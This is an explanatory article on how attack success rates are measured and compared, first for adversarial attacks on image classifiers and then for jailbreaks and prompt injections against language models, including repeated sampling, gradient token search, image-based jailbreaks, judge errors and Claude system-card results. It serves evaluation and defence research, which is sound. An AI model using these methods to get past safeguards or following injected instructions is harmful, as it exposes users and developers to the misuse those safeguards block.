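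Adding the two success rates would give 75%, which is too high because it counts image 3 twice. With only the two rates, a reader can tell that the combined rate is between 37.5% and 75%, but can't calculate it. Anyone combining published attacks therefore needs each attack's result on each image.

AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones. If B came after A, it would run only on images 4 to 8 and flip two of the five. That 40% depends on the order of the attacks and is not comparable with B's own success rate of 37.5%. In an example that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) provide with their *RobustBench* software, the network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD on cross-entropy flipped 19 of the 46, and APGD on DLR then flipped only 1 of the remaining 27. This result makes the DLR attack look weak, which is misleading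 because the attack was not run on the 19 easier images.

Combining attacks can help even when one is already strong. Another CIFAR-10 network had 29.10% accuracy under FAB, 29.73% under APGD on DLR and 26.93% under all four attacks combined. For at least 2.17% of the test images, FAB failed and another attack succeeded.

### More than 50 published networks, tested again

The AutoAttack paper tested the attack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and 49 of these networks were deterministic. For 48 of the 49, robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8, and one MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0%. On the remaining network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in an evaluation that had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

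Each of the four attacks did much worse than the best of the others on at least one network. The largest gap was 12 percentage points for APGD with the DLR loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with the cross-entropy loss. On the network with the 89-point gap, testing only with the cross-entropy version would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%.

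Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so PGD results may be less reliable on MNIST than on colour photographs.

One MNIST network was certified robust on 93.32% of the test images, and AutoAttack found no adversarial example for 93.96%. So at most 0.64% of the images can have an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed. The network's designers trained it to be easy to certify, so AutoAttack may miss more on other networks.

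### RobustBench's rules and best scores

Croce and colleagues turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard, RobustBench. They exclude three kinds of network:

- networks whose gradients are generally zero
- networks with random steps
- networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying an image

RobustBench excludes some types of defence, including those that use randomness, because its organisers think that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder and that no standard attack tests them reliably. The ban on randomness rules out diffusion purification, for example. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the network's weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers mark the occasional exception as unverified.

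AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check because of a network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Giving Square Attack 30 restarts lowered accuracy to 7.40%. Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks, and the RobustBench leaderboard then lists the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's.

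The tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software list these best scores. The last column follows from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
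| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

The newest entries in these tables date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 networks from the same four leaderboards in July 2026, and the newest CIFAR-10 networks in the survey were also from 2024.

The two sources differ on which CIFAR-10 network is the most robust in ℓ∞. Bunzel names MeanSparse, with 75.28%, but the tables put it second, with 73.10%. This is probably because Bunzel used the accuracy under AutoAttack and the tables give the lowest accuracy under any known attack. An older entry fits this explanation. The leaderboard showed 66.58% for it under AutoAttack and 66.56% as the lowest known figure, and the tables list 66.56%. If so, a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by 2.18 points and moved it from first place to second.

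Bunzel also points out that papers on robust networks rarely report an ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified images. The robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, on average by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

### What a reported rate must state

RobustBench heads its main leaderboard with the dataset, the norm, the budget and the word "untargeted". The attack and the test images are the same for every entry, so that is enough there. A rate in a separate paper needs more:

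- **The denominator.** In the ten-image example, the same result is a 62.5% success rate among correctly classified images and a 70% error rate among all images.
- **The goal.** AutoAttack aims at particular wrong classes but counts any wrong label as a success, so its result is untargeted. A paper that counted only the intended label would report a lower rate for the same attack.
- **The norm and the budget.** A budget of 0.5 is small in ℓ2 but in ℓ∞ is enough to turn any image grey.
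- **The steps, step size and restarts.** The paper should also say whether one successful restart is enough.
- **The images.** Readers need to know how many there were and how the researchers chose them.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives all of this for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The attack was untargeted PGD in ℓ∞ with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts, and an image counted as flipped if any start succeeded. Robust accuracy was measured over all 10,000 test images. At a budget of ε = 0.1, one network had 86.02% clean accuracy and 72.98% robust accuracy, so the attack's success rate on correctly classified images was 15.2%.

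Small differences between evaluations can shift a network's robust accuracy by about half a percentage point. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, retested several RobustBench entries. The top CIFAR-10 network scored 74.1%, compared with 73.71% on RobustBench, and a 2023 network scored 71.3%, compared with 70.69%. A shortened attack would raise these scores, but it can't be the only difference, because the 2023 network's clean accuracy also changed, from 93.25% to 93.4%.

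Wang's own defence raised the top network's score to 76.4%. Wang reports a gain of 2.3 points over the new baseline of 74.1%, rather than 2.7 points over the published 73.71%. This is the fair comparison because the same attack settings produced both the 76.4% and the 74.1%.

### Ten steps or two hundred

The number of steps can matter far more than that. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks, most or all of them with ordinary training, on 100 ImageNet classes. They used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and five restarts at each of two step sizes, first with 10 steps and then with 200. (They call the number of steps the "budget", a word that here means ε.)

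On ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps of the attack and 8.4% survived 200. The attack's success rate therefore rose from 39.9% to 91.6% with no change to the network, the images or ε. On another network, DINO ViT-S/16, the survival rate fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would have the largest drops, since its rank correlation with the size of the drop was close to zero (−0.006).

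The 10-step runs took 2.15 hours of graphics-processor time for all 42 networks, and the 200-step runs took 41.03, so Huang and colleagues looked for a measure from the short runs that would predict the later loss. Their measure, drift, is the extra drop in the true class's lead over its closest rival when the attack takes 10 steps instead of one, divided by the drop that a linear approximation predicts. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811. A large drift means that repeated steps lower the lead much further than one step does, so it makes sense that even more steps would lower it further still.

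Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. If there had been time to run the 200-step attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the largest drift would have identified 11 of the 17, and choosing by survival rate would have identified 5.

Huang and colleagues counted an image as flipped only if one particular rival class overtook the true class, so their survival rates may be slightly too high. When they let any rival class count, the correlation was still 0.797.

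But more steps don't always help. Durgule found that the average loss levelled off before step 20. AutoAttack's designers warn against judging an attack by its number of steps, since PGD with a poor step size can stall early. A better check is to run the attack for longer and see whether the success rate still rises.

### Success against budget

A rate at one budget is a single point on a curve, which usually plots success rate or robust accuracy against the budget. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of 0 and falls as the budget grows. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. If the measured curve rises, the search failed at the larger budget on some inputs where it had succeeded at a smaller one.

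Unlike attacks that look for the smallest change, PGD needs a separate run for each point on the curve. Durgule's results give three points for each of two networks:

| Network | Budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks of size 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained against attacks of size 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at 0.1 is more accurate without an attack, slightly less accurate under attack at 0.1, and almost useless at 0.2. Someone who tested only at 0.1 would see a 2.3-point gap and might choose between the networks on clean accuracy, unaware of the 60-point gap at 0.2.

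Durgule makes a similar mistake when interpreting the loss. The two networks had similar average losses under attack, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies differed by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that loss is a poor guide to robustness. However, the 60-point gap comes from attacks at 0.2, while the losses come from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies were also close.

### AttackBench: scoring attacks over the whole curve

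*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses these curves to compare attacks instead of networks. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks.

To make the comparison fair, AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. Computing the output counts as one pass and computing the gradient as another, so a simple attack gets 1,000 steps. AttackBench stops an attack that reaches the limit and keeps the best adversarial example the attack has found. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it also searches for the smallest budget that works, and the passes this takes count towards the limit.

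The score, called optimality, compares an attack with all the attacks combined. For each image, d* is the smallest distance at which any attack succeeded. The largest of these distances is ε₀, the budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified. Then

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

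where both curves show robust accuracy from a budget of 0 to ε₀. An image counts towards the area until the budget reaches its distance, so the formula simplifies. If an attack succeeds on an image at distance d, the image earns ε₀ − d points, and it earns 0 if the attack fails or needs more than ε₀. Optimality is the attack's total divided by the total for the combined attacks.

If four images have d* values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then ε₀ is 4 and the combined attacks score 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 points.

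| Distances found | Success rate without a limit | Points | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2.5, 3, 4 | 100% | 5.5 | 92% |
| 1, 2, 3, none | 75% | 6 | 100% |
| none, 2, 3, 4 | 75% | 3 | 50% |

The score falls by half if the attack misses the easiest image but does not change if it misses the hardest. Cinà and colleagues say a perfect score means that the attack found the smallest change for every image, but the attack in the second row gets a perfect score despite missing the hardest one. A single miss hardly affects the score when there are thousands of images, but failures on robust images still lower it only slightly, so it should be read together with the success rate, which they also report.

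In ℓ∞, the targeted version of APGD ranked first on both datasets, with an average optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. In ℓ2, DDN ranked first, scoring 92.9% on CIFAR-10, level with APGD. DDN, by Rony and colleagues, needs neither a penalty nor a constant c. Rony is also an author of AttackBench, but the code is public, so others can check the ranking. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all normalised the gradient so that its length did not determine the length of the step.

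Different implementations of the same attack could produce very different results, so a paper that names only "APGD" doesn't identify which version was used. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART software library scored 26%. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the program could try smaller budgets. Its low score is therefore partly due to the limit on passes and might improve with a higher limit. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original optimised cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

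Some implementations failed even with no limit on how much the image could be changed. For example, the Foolbox library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Optimality measures an attack's distance from the best known attack, not from the true minimum, which only a complete verifier could compute. If all 102 implementations miss the same adversarial example, the omission does not affect their scores.

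### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images a network might face, so any rate measured on it is partly a matter of luck. For a measured rate p and n independently drawn images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 images and a rate near 50%, this is about 3 percentage points either way. For a success rate, n is the number of correctly classified images.

The formula does not work when an attack never succeeds, because it then gives a margin of 0. Instead, we can find the highest true rate at which this result would not be very unlikely. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of no successes in 100 tries would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so such a result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

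| Images | Margin near 50% | Margin near 10% | Highest true rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points | 0.03% |

Accuracy measured on a small sample can be far off. In the 50-image example from the RobustBench software, two of AutoAttack's four attacks left 52% of the images correctly classified. The full AutoAttack is stronger and should give a lower figure, but it left 59.53% on all 10,000 test images. With 50 images the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so chance easily explains the difference.

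The choice of test images can also decide places on a leaderboard. The two best ImageNet networks on RobustBench score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that Croce and colleagues use. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Both networks are tested on the same images, so they should be compared by counting the images that only one of them classifies correctly under attack. If there were 200 such images and the networks were equally robust, a difference of 14 or more would arise by chance about a third of the time. Wang drew a separate sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, on which what appears to be the top network scored 58.3%. Chance could also explain the difference between that score and 59.68%.

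The margin of error reflects only the random choice of test images, not the strength of the attack. Huang and colleagues used 994 images, so the 60.1% survival rate for ViT-B/16 after 10 steps has a margin of a little over 3 percentage points, but the rate after 200 steps was almost 52 points lower.

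## Attack success rates for language models

Researchers can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing two labels. But a language model returns text, so someone has to judge whether that text is the harmful answer the attacker wanted. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker who fails can try the same prompt again.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers usually report an attack success rate for each, but that rate depends heavily on who or what judges success and on the number of tries.

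### What changes when the output is text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, divides the logits by a temperature, converts them to probabilities with softmax and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. As in defensive distillation, a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.51. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the token with the highest logit, so in principle it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

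Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0. Unless the developer rules out unlikely tokens, any prompt therefore has some tiny chance of producing any answer, including a harmful one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, suggest counting a prompt as adversarial if the probability of a harmful output exceeds a chosen threshold. Whether an adversarial example exists then depends on that threshold. They avoided having to choose one in their experiments by setting the temperature to 0.

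A limit on distance also matters less, because a jailbreak doesn't have to look like an ordinary prompt. Researchers instead limit how many tokens the attacker controls or how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Why a compliant opening is not enough

An attack can't easily optimise the harmfulness of a whole answer, because the model would first have to write the answer one token at a time. Carlini and colleagues instead use a relaxed objective, the probability that the answer begins with a particular harmful phrase, which takes a single pass through the network to compute. They found that when a model begins with harmful text, it usually continues in the same way.

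In a few tests, a model produced an abusive phrase and then backed away from it, once by adding that it was only joking and once by noting that such language was inappropriate. The automatic check for attack success looked only for the toxic words, so it counted both answers as successes.

The probability of a harmful answer has two parts:

P(harmful) = P(opening) × P(harmful after that opening) + P(any other opening) × P(harmful after another opening)

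The attack raises only P(opening). In a made-up example, two prompts have these probabilities:

| Prompt | Chosen opening | Harmful after it | Harmful after another opening | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Second | 1% | 90% | 50% | 50.4% |

An attack that maximises the probability of the opening selects the first prompt, although the second is more than five times as likely to produce a harmful answer. With the second prompt, the model might begin with a warning and then comply. Improving the attack's objective therefore doesn't always make a harmful answer more likely, just as reducing cross-entropy doesn't always reduce classification error.

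The objective can be an unreliable guide even to whether the opening itself appears. The loss for an opening is the sum of its tokens' cross-entropy losses, but at a temperature of 0 the opening appears only if every token is the most likely at its position. If a prompt gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.8, the loss is 2.23 and the opening appears every time. If another prompt gives the first token a probability of 0.4, a competing token 0.6, and each of the other nine tokens close to 1, the loss is only 0.92 but the opening never appears.

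### Brute force and gradient attacks on the same tests

Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, that use gradients to choose tokens. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to try to make the model output a toxic phrase. The models tested were GPT-2, an early model with no chat training; LLaMA, which had only chat training; and Vicuna, which was also trained against harmful output.

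| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The low rates for Vicuna could mean that its training had made it robust or that the attacks were too weak. To find out, the researchers built tests with known solutions, following the same idea as the binarization test for image defences:

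1. Take a piece of text that the model nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it almost always writes "Obama".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of the text, and record how the model continues each time. Try every sequence if possible, and otherwise a random million.
3. Choose a continuation that appears only about once in a million sequences.
4. Run the attack and check whether it finds any sequence that produces this continuation.

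At least one solution exists for each test, because brute force has already found it. The attacks mostly failed, even with up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution used:

| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
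| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the researchers kept only tests that it had solved. ARCA missed nearly 90% of the solutions when it had the same number of tokens. These results show that the attacks' failures on Vicuna were poor evidence of robustness, but they do not show that Vicuna had harmful adversarial prompts, because all the tests used GPT-2 and harmless target words.

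The attacks fail partly because text is discrete. An attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move a word slightly towards another word, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try. Carlini and colleagues therefore also attacked models that accept both images and text. PGD on the image made all four models they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. This 100% success rate means little by itself because the attack could change the image almost without limit, but the average ℓ2 distances were small, from 0.86 to 3.91.

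An image can produce internal values that no text can, so this success did not prove that harmful text prompts existed. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would find them. A month later, Zou and colleagues published such an attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). In October 2025, researchers re-tested published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences did far worse than their designers had reported.

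### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability. Defining that probability requires three choices:

- a criterion for which answers count as a success
- a distribution of harmful requests, from which the tested requests are a sample
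- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model and the resources available

A fourth choice is how to combine the results of several attempts at the same request. Once all four choices are fixed, the attack success probability is the chance that an attacker gets a harmful answer to a randomly drawn request.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment could look better even if it did nothing, and a larger trial would not correct this. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each measured rate accurately estimates its probability. A biased judge or badly chosen requests can violate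 this condition.

The same experiment can produce very different success rates depending on how its results are combined. Suppose an attacker has ten harmful requests and three prompt templates, and any request can be inserted into any template. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The first template works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
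|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 7 of 30 | 23% |
| Success of the best single template | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Share of requests that any template breaks | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Published papers call all of these "attack success rate", and narrower terms are ambiguous too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means success with the best single template in one paper and success with at least one variant in another. The 40% is also probably higher than the success rate on new requests would be, because the attacker chose the best template after testing all three on these ten.

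### One try or many

If an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on every prompt at each try, and tries are independent, the chance that 50 tries all fail on a given prompt is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty tries would therefore break about 99.5% of the prompts. If the attack instead always succeeds on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the success rate for a single try is also 10%, but 50 tries break only 10% of the prompts.

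These are the two extremes. If the average success rate for one try is p and tries are independent, the share of prompts broken in K tries lies between

p and 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack's success rate over many tries depends on how evenly the chances of success are spread over the prompts, so it cannot be calculated from the one-try rate alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two. It reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat for Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that samples answers under many settings, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation used 49 settings and sampled eight answers with each, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge then decided whether it was harmful. GCG's search ran for 500 steps, and the comparison used one sampled answer to the final prompt.

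With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate against GCG's 31% therefore does not show that it is the better attack, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using prompts from different steps of its search. Testing only the final prompt may also have missed successes from earlier steps, a mistake that Pintor and colleagues had found in attacks on image classifiers.

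### 100 prompts with repeated sampling

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful prompts and the same 49 settings, but sampled 49 answers for each combination. That makes 240,100 answers per model. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. For each setting, they calculated two rates:

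- the one-try rate, which is the average chance that a single answer is harmful
- the 49-try rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among 49

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try success rate stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The 49-try rate rose with temperature and when the settings let the model choose from more tokens. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The new results mostly contradict this for a single try, although the one-try rate rose more clearly with temperature on the smaller 7B model.

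Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but gave a small chance to more of the prompts that had practically none. For example, suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 might succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5% of the time.

| Temperature | One-try rate | 49-try rate |
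|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% |
| High | 20% | 93.5% |

The one-try rate stays the same because the lower success rate on the easy prompts cancels out the higher success rate on the hard ones. With 49 tries, attacks on the easy prompts still succeed almost every time, and attacks on most of the hard ones now succeed at least once.

This part of the analysis assumes that the judge is always right. However, the judge was a small language model trained as a classifier, and each extra try gives it another chance to wrongly report a success. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would report a success within 49 tries for 39% of prompts that never produced a harmful answer. High temperatures also make text less coherent, which may make the judge less accurate. Some of the increase in the 49-try rate could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

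In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sent each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a new jailbreak that gets many tries should at least beat plain repetition, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend as a standard baseline.

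### Harmful requests that are not harmful

An attack success rate can include prompts that the model would have complied with anyway. Chu and colleagues wrote these 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of large AI developers, but the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with 80% or more in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly not violations. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden but did not ask it to do so. Chu and colleagues had concluded that models were especially vulnerable in this category, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5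 and GPT-4.

This also limits how well the 83% success rate from plain repetition measures safety, since an unknown share of the successes are helpful answers to acceptable questions. The comparison with jailbreaks is still useful because all the methods were tested on the same prompts.

Comparisons between categories are also unreliable because nobody has checked that their prompts are equally difficult. A model may do worse on one category only because that category's prompts are milder.

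### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss real successes, and it can flag failures as successes. If it catches a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the successes and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures, the expected one-try rate is

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. The reported rate is then

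0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

The success rate measured by the judge is 14%, almost three times the true rate of 5%, and about two thirds of the attacks it counts as successes failed. If a new defence cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, a reduction of 80%, the measured rate would fall only from 14% to 10.8%, a reduction of about 23%.

When the two error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

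true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05, as it should. To use the formula, researchers need to check the judge against human labels, ideally for each model and each attack.

A weak attack on an image classifier can only overstate the classifier's robustness, but false positives from an unreliable judge can also make a language model look less safe than it is. The success rate measured with such a judge is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

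Equal accuracy on two models is no protection. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The following error rates produce these results:

| Model | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
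| B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Judges make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose jailbreak was the best in the comparison above, noted that their judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In one of their comparisons, the choice of judge also changed which model had the higher success rate. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

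The length of the answer can also affect the success rate. HarmBench, a standard set of tests, found lower success rates when models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is the cause, since adding text to a harmful answer should not normally make it harmless. But a longer answer gives a model more room to back away from what it wrote, so the effect may also depend on whether the criterion counts such an answer as harmful.

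### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the judge matters by applying eight of them to identical answers. They took 520 harmful requests and attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with GCG. One researcher then labelled all 1,040 answers by hand, following a written guideline, and counted 48 as successes, or 4.6%. The results for four of the judges were:

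| Judge | Labelled successes found, of 48 | Other answers flagged, of 992 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

The attack success rate reported using OpenAI Moderation is the closest to the human one, but OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 successes. The rates are close because its false alarms nearly cancelled out its misses, so a rate close to the human one does not show that a judge is reliable.

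Which model appeared safer also depended on the judge. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests with Llama 2 and 5.0% with Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% by the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% by OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It receives only the answer, and it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

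Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. Llama 3 once answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody that would mislead nobody. The human guideline required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking it counted any answer with steps to follow as harmful, even if the steps would not work. Another researcher could reasonably define harm differently, and Wan and colleagues present their labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

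Even with a single judge, the success rate can change with the score that counts as a success. One of the eight judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on testing language models in this way. Sixty-six reported success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge. The researchers recommend that papers state the criterion, the judge's instructions and version, and the cutoff, and that they check the judge on a small labelled sample.

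GCG's 4.2% success rate on Llama 2 7B is below the 31% reported for Llama 2 13B in the comparison with Generation Exploitation. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the larger model is more vulnerable.

### Prompt injection in system cards

Some of the system cards in which AI developers describe how they tested a new model now give prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company tested on tasks in a graphical interface. The last column shows what the success rate over many tries would be if tries were independent and each had the same chance of succeeding against every target.

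| Model | Attempts | Success rate | If all targets were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

After ten attempts, the success rate against Opus 4.5 is close to the rate predicted if all targets were equally vulnerable. After 100 attempts, it is far below the prediction, so either some targets must be much harder to break than others or later attempts must repeat what has already failed. The 4.7% success rate for a single attempt was not enough to predict whether 100 attempts would break 5% of the targets or nearly all of them.

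Success rates also depend on the model's task and the software around it. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment without safeguards, and 2.09% did with them. The attacker in that test adapted its attacks to the model, and the environment may also have been different, so these figures don't show that the newer model is easier to attack.

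Rates have since fallen. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in Gray Swan's general test had a 5.5% success rate after 15 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. With so few scenarios, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the difficulty of measuring such rare events. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested as an agent, so resistance to prompt injection does not imply resistance to a malicious user.

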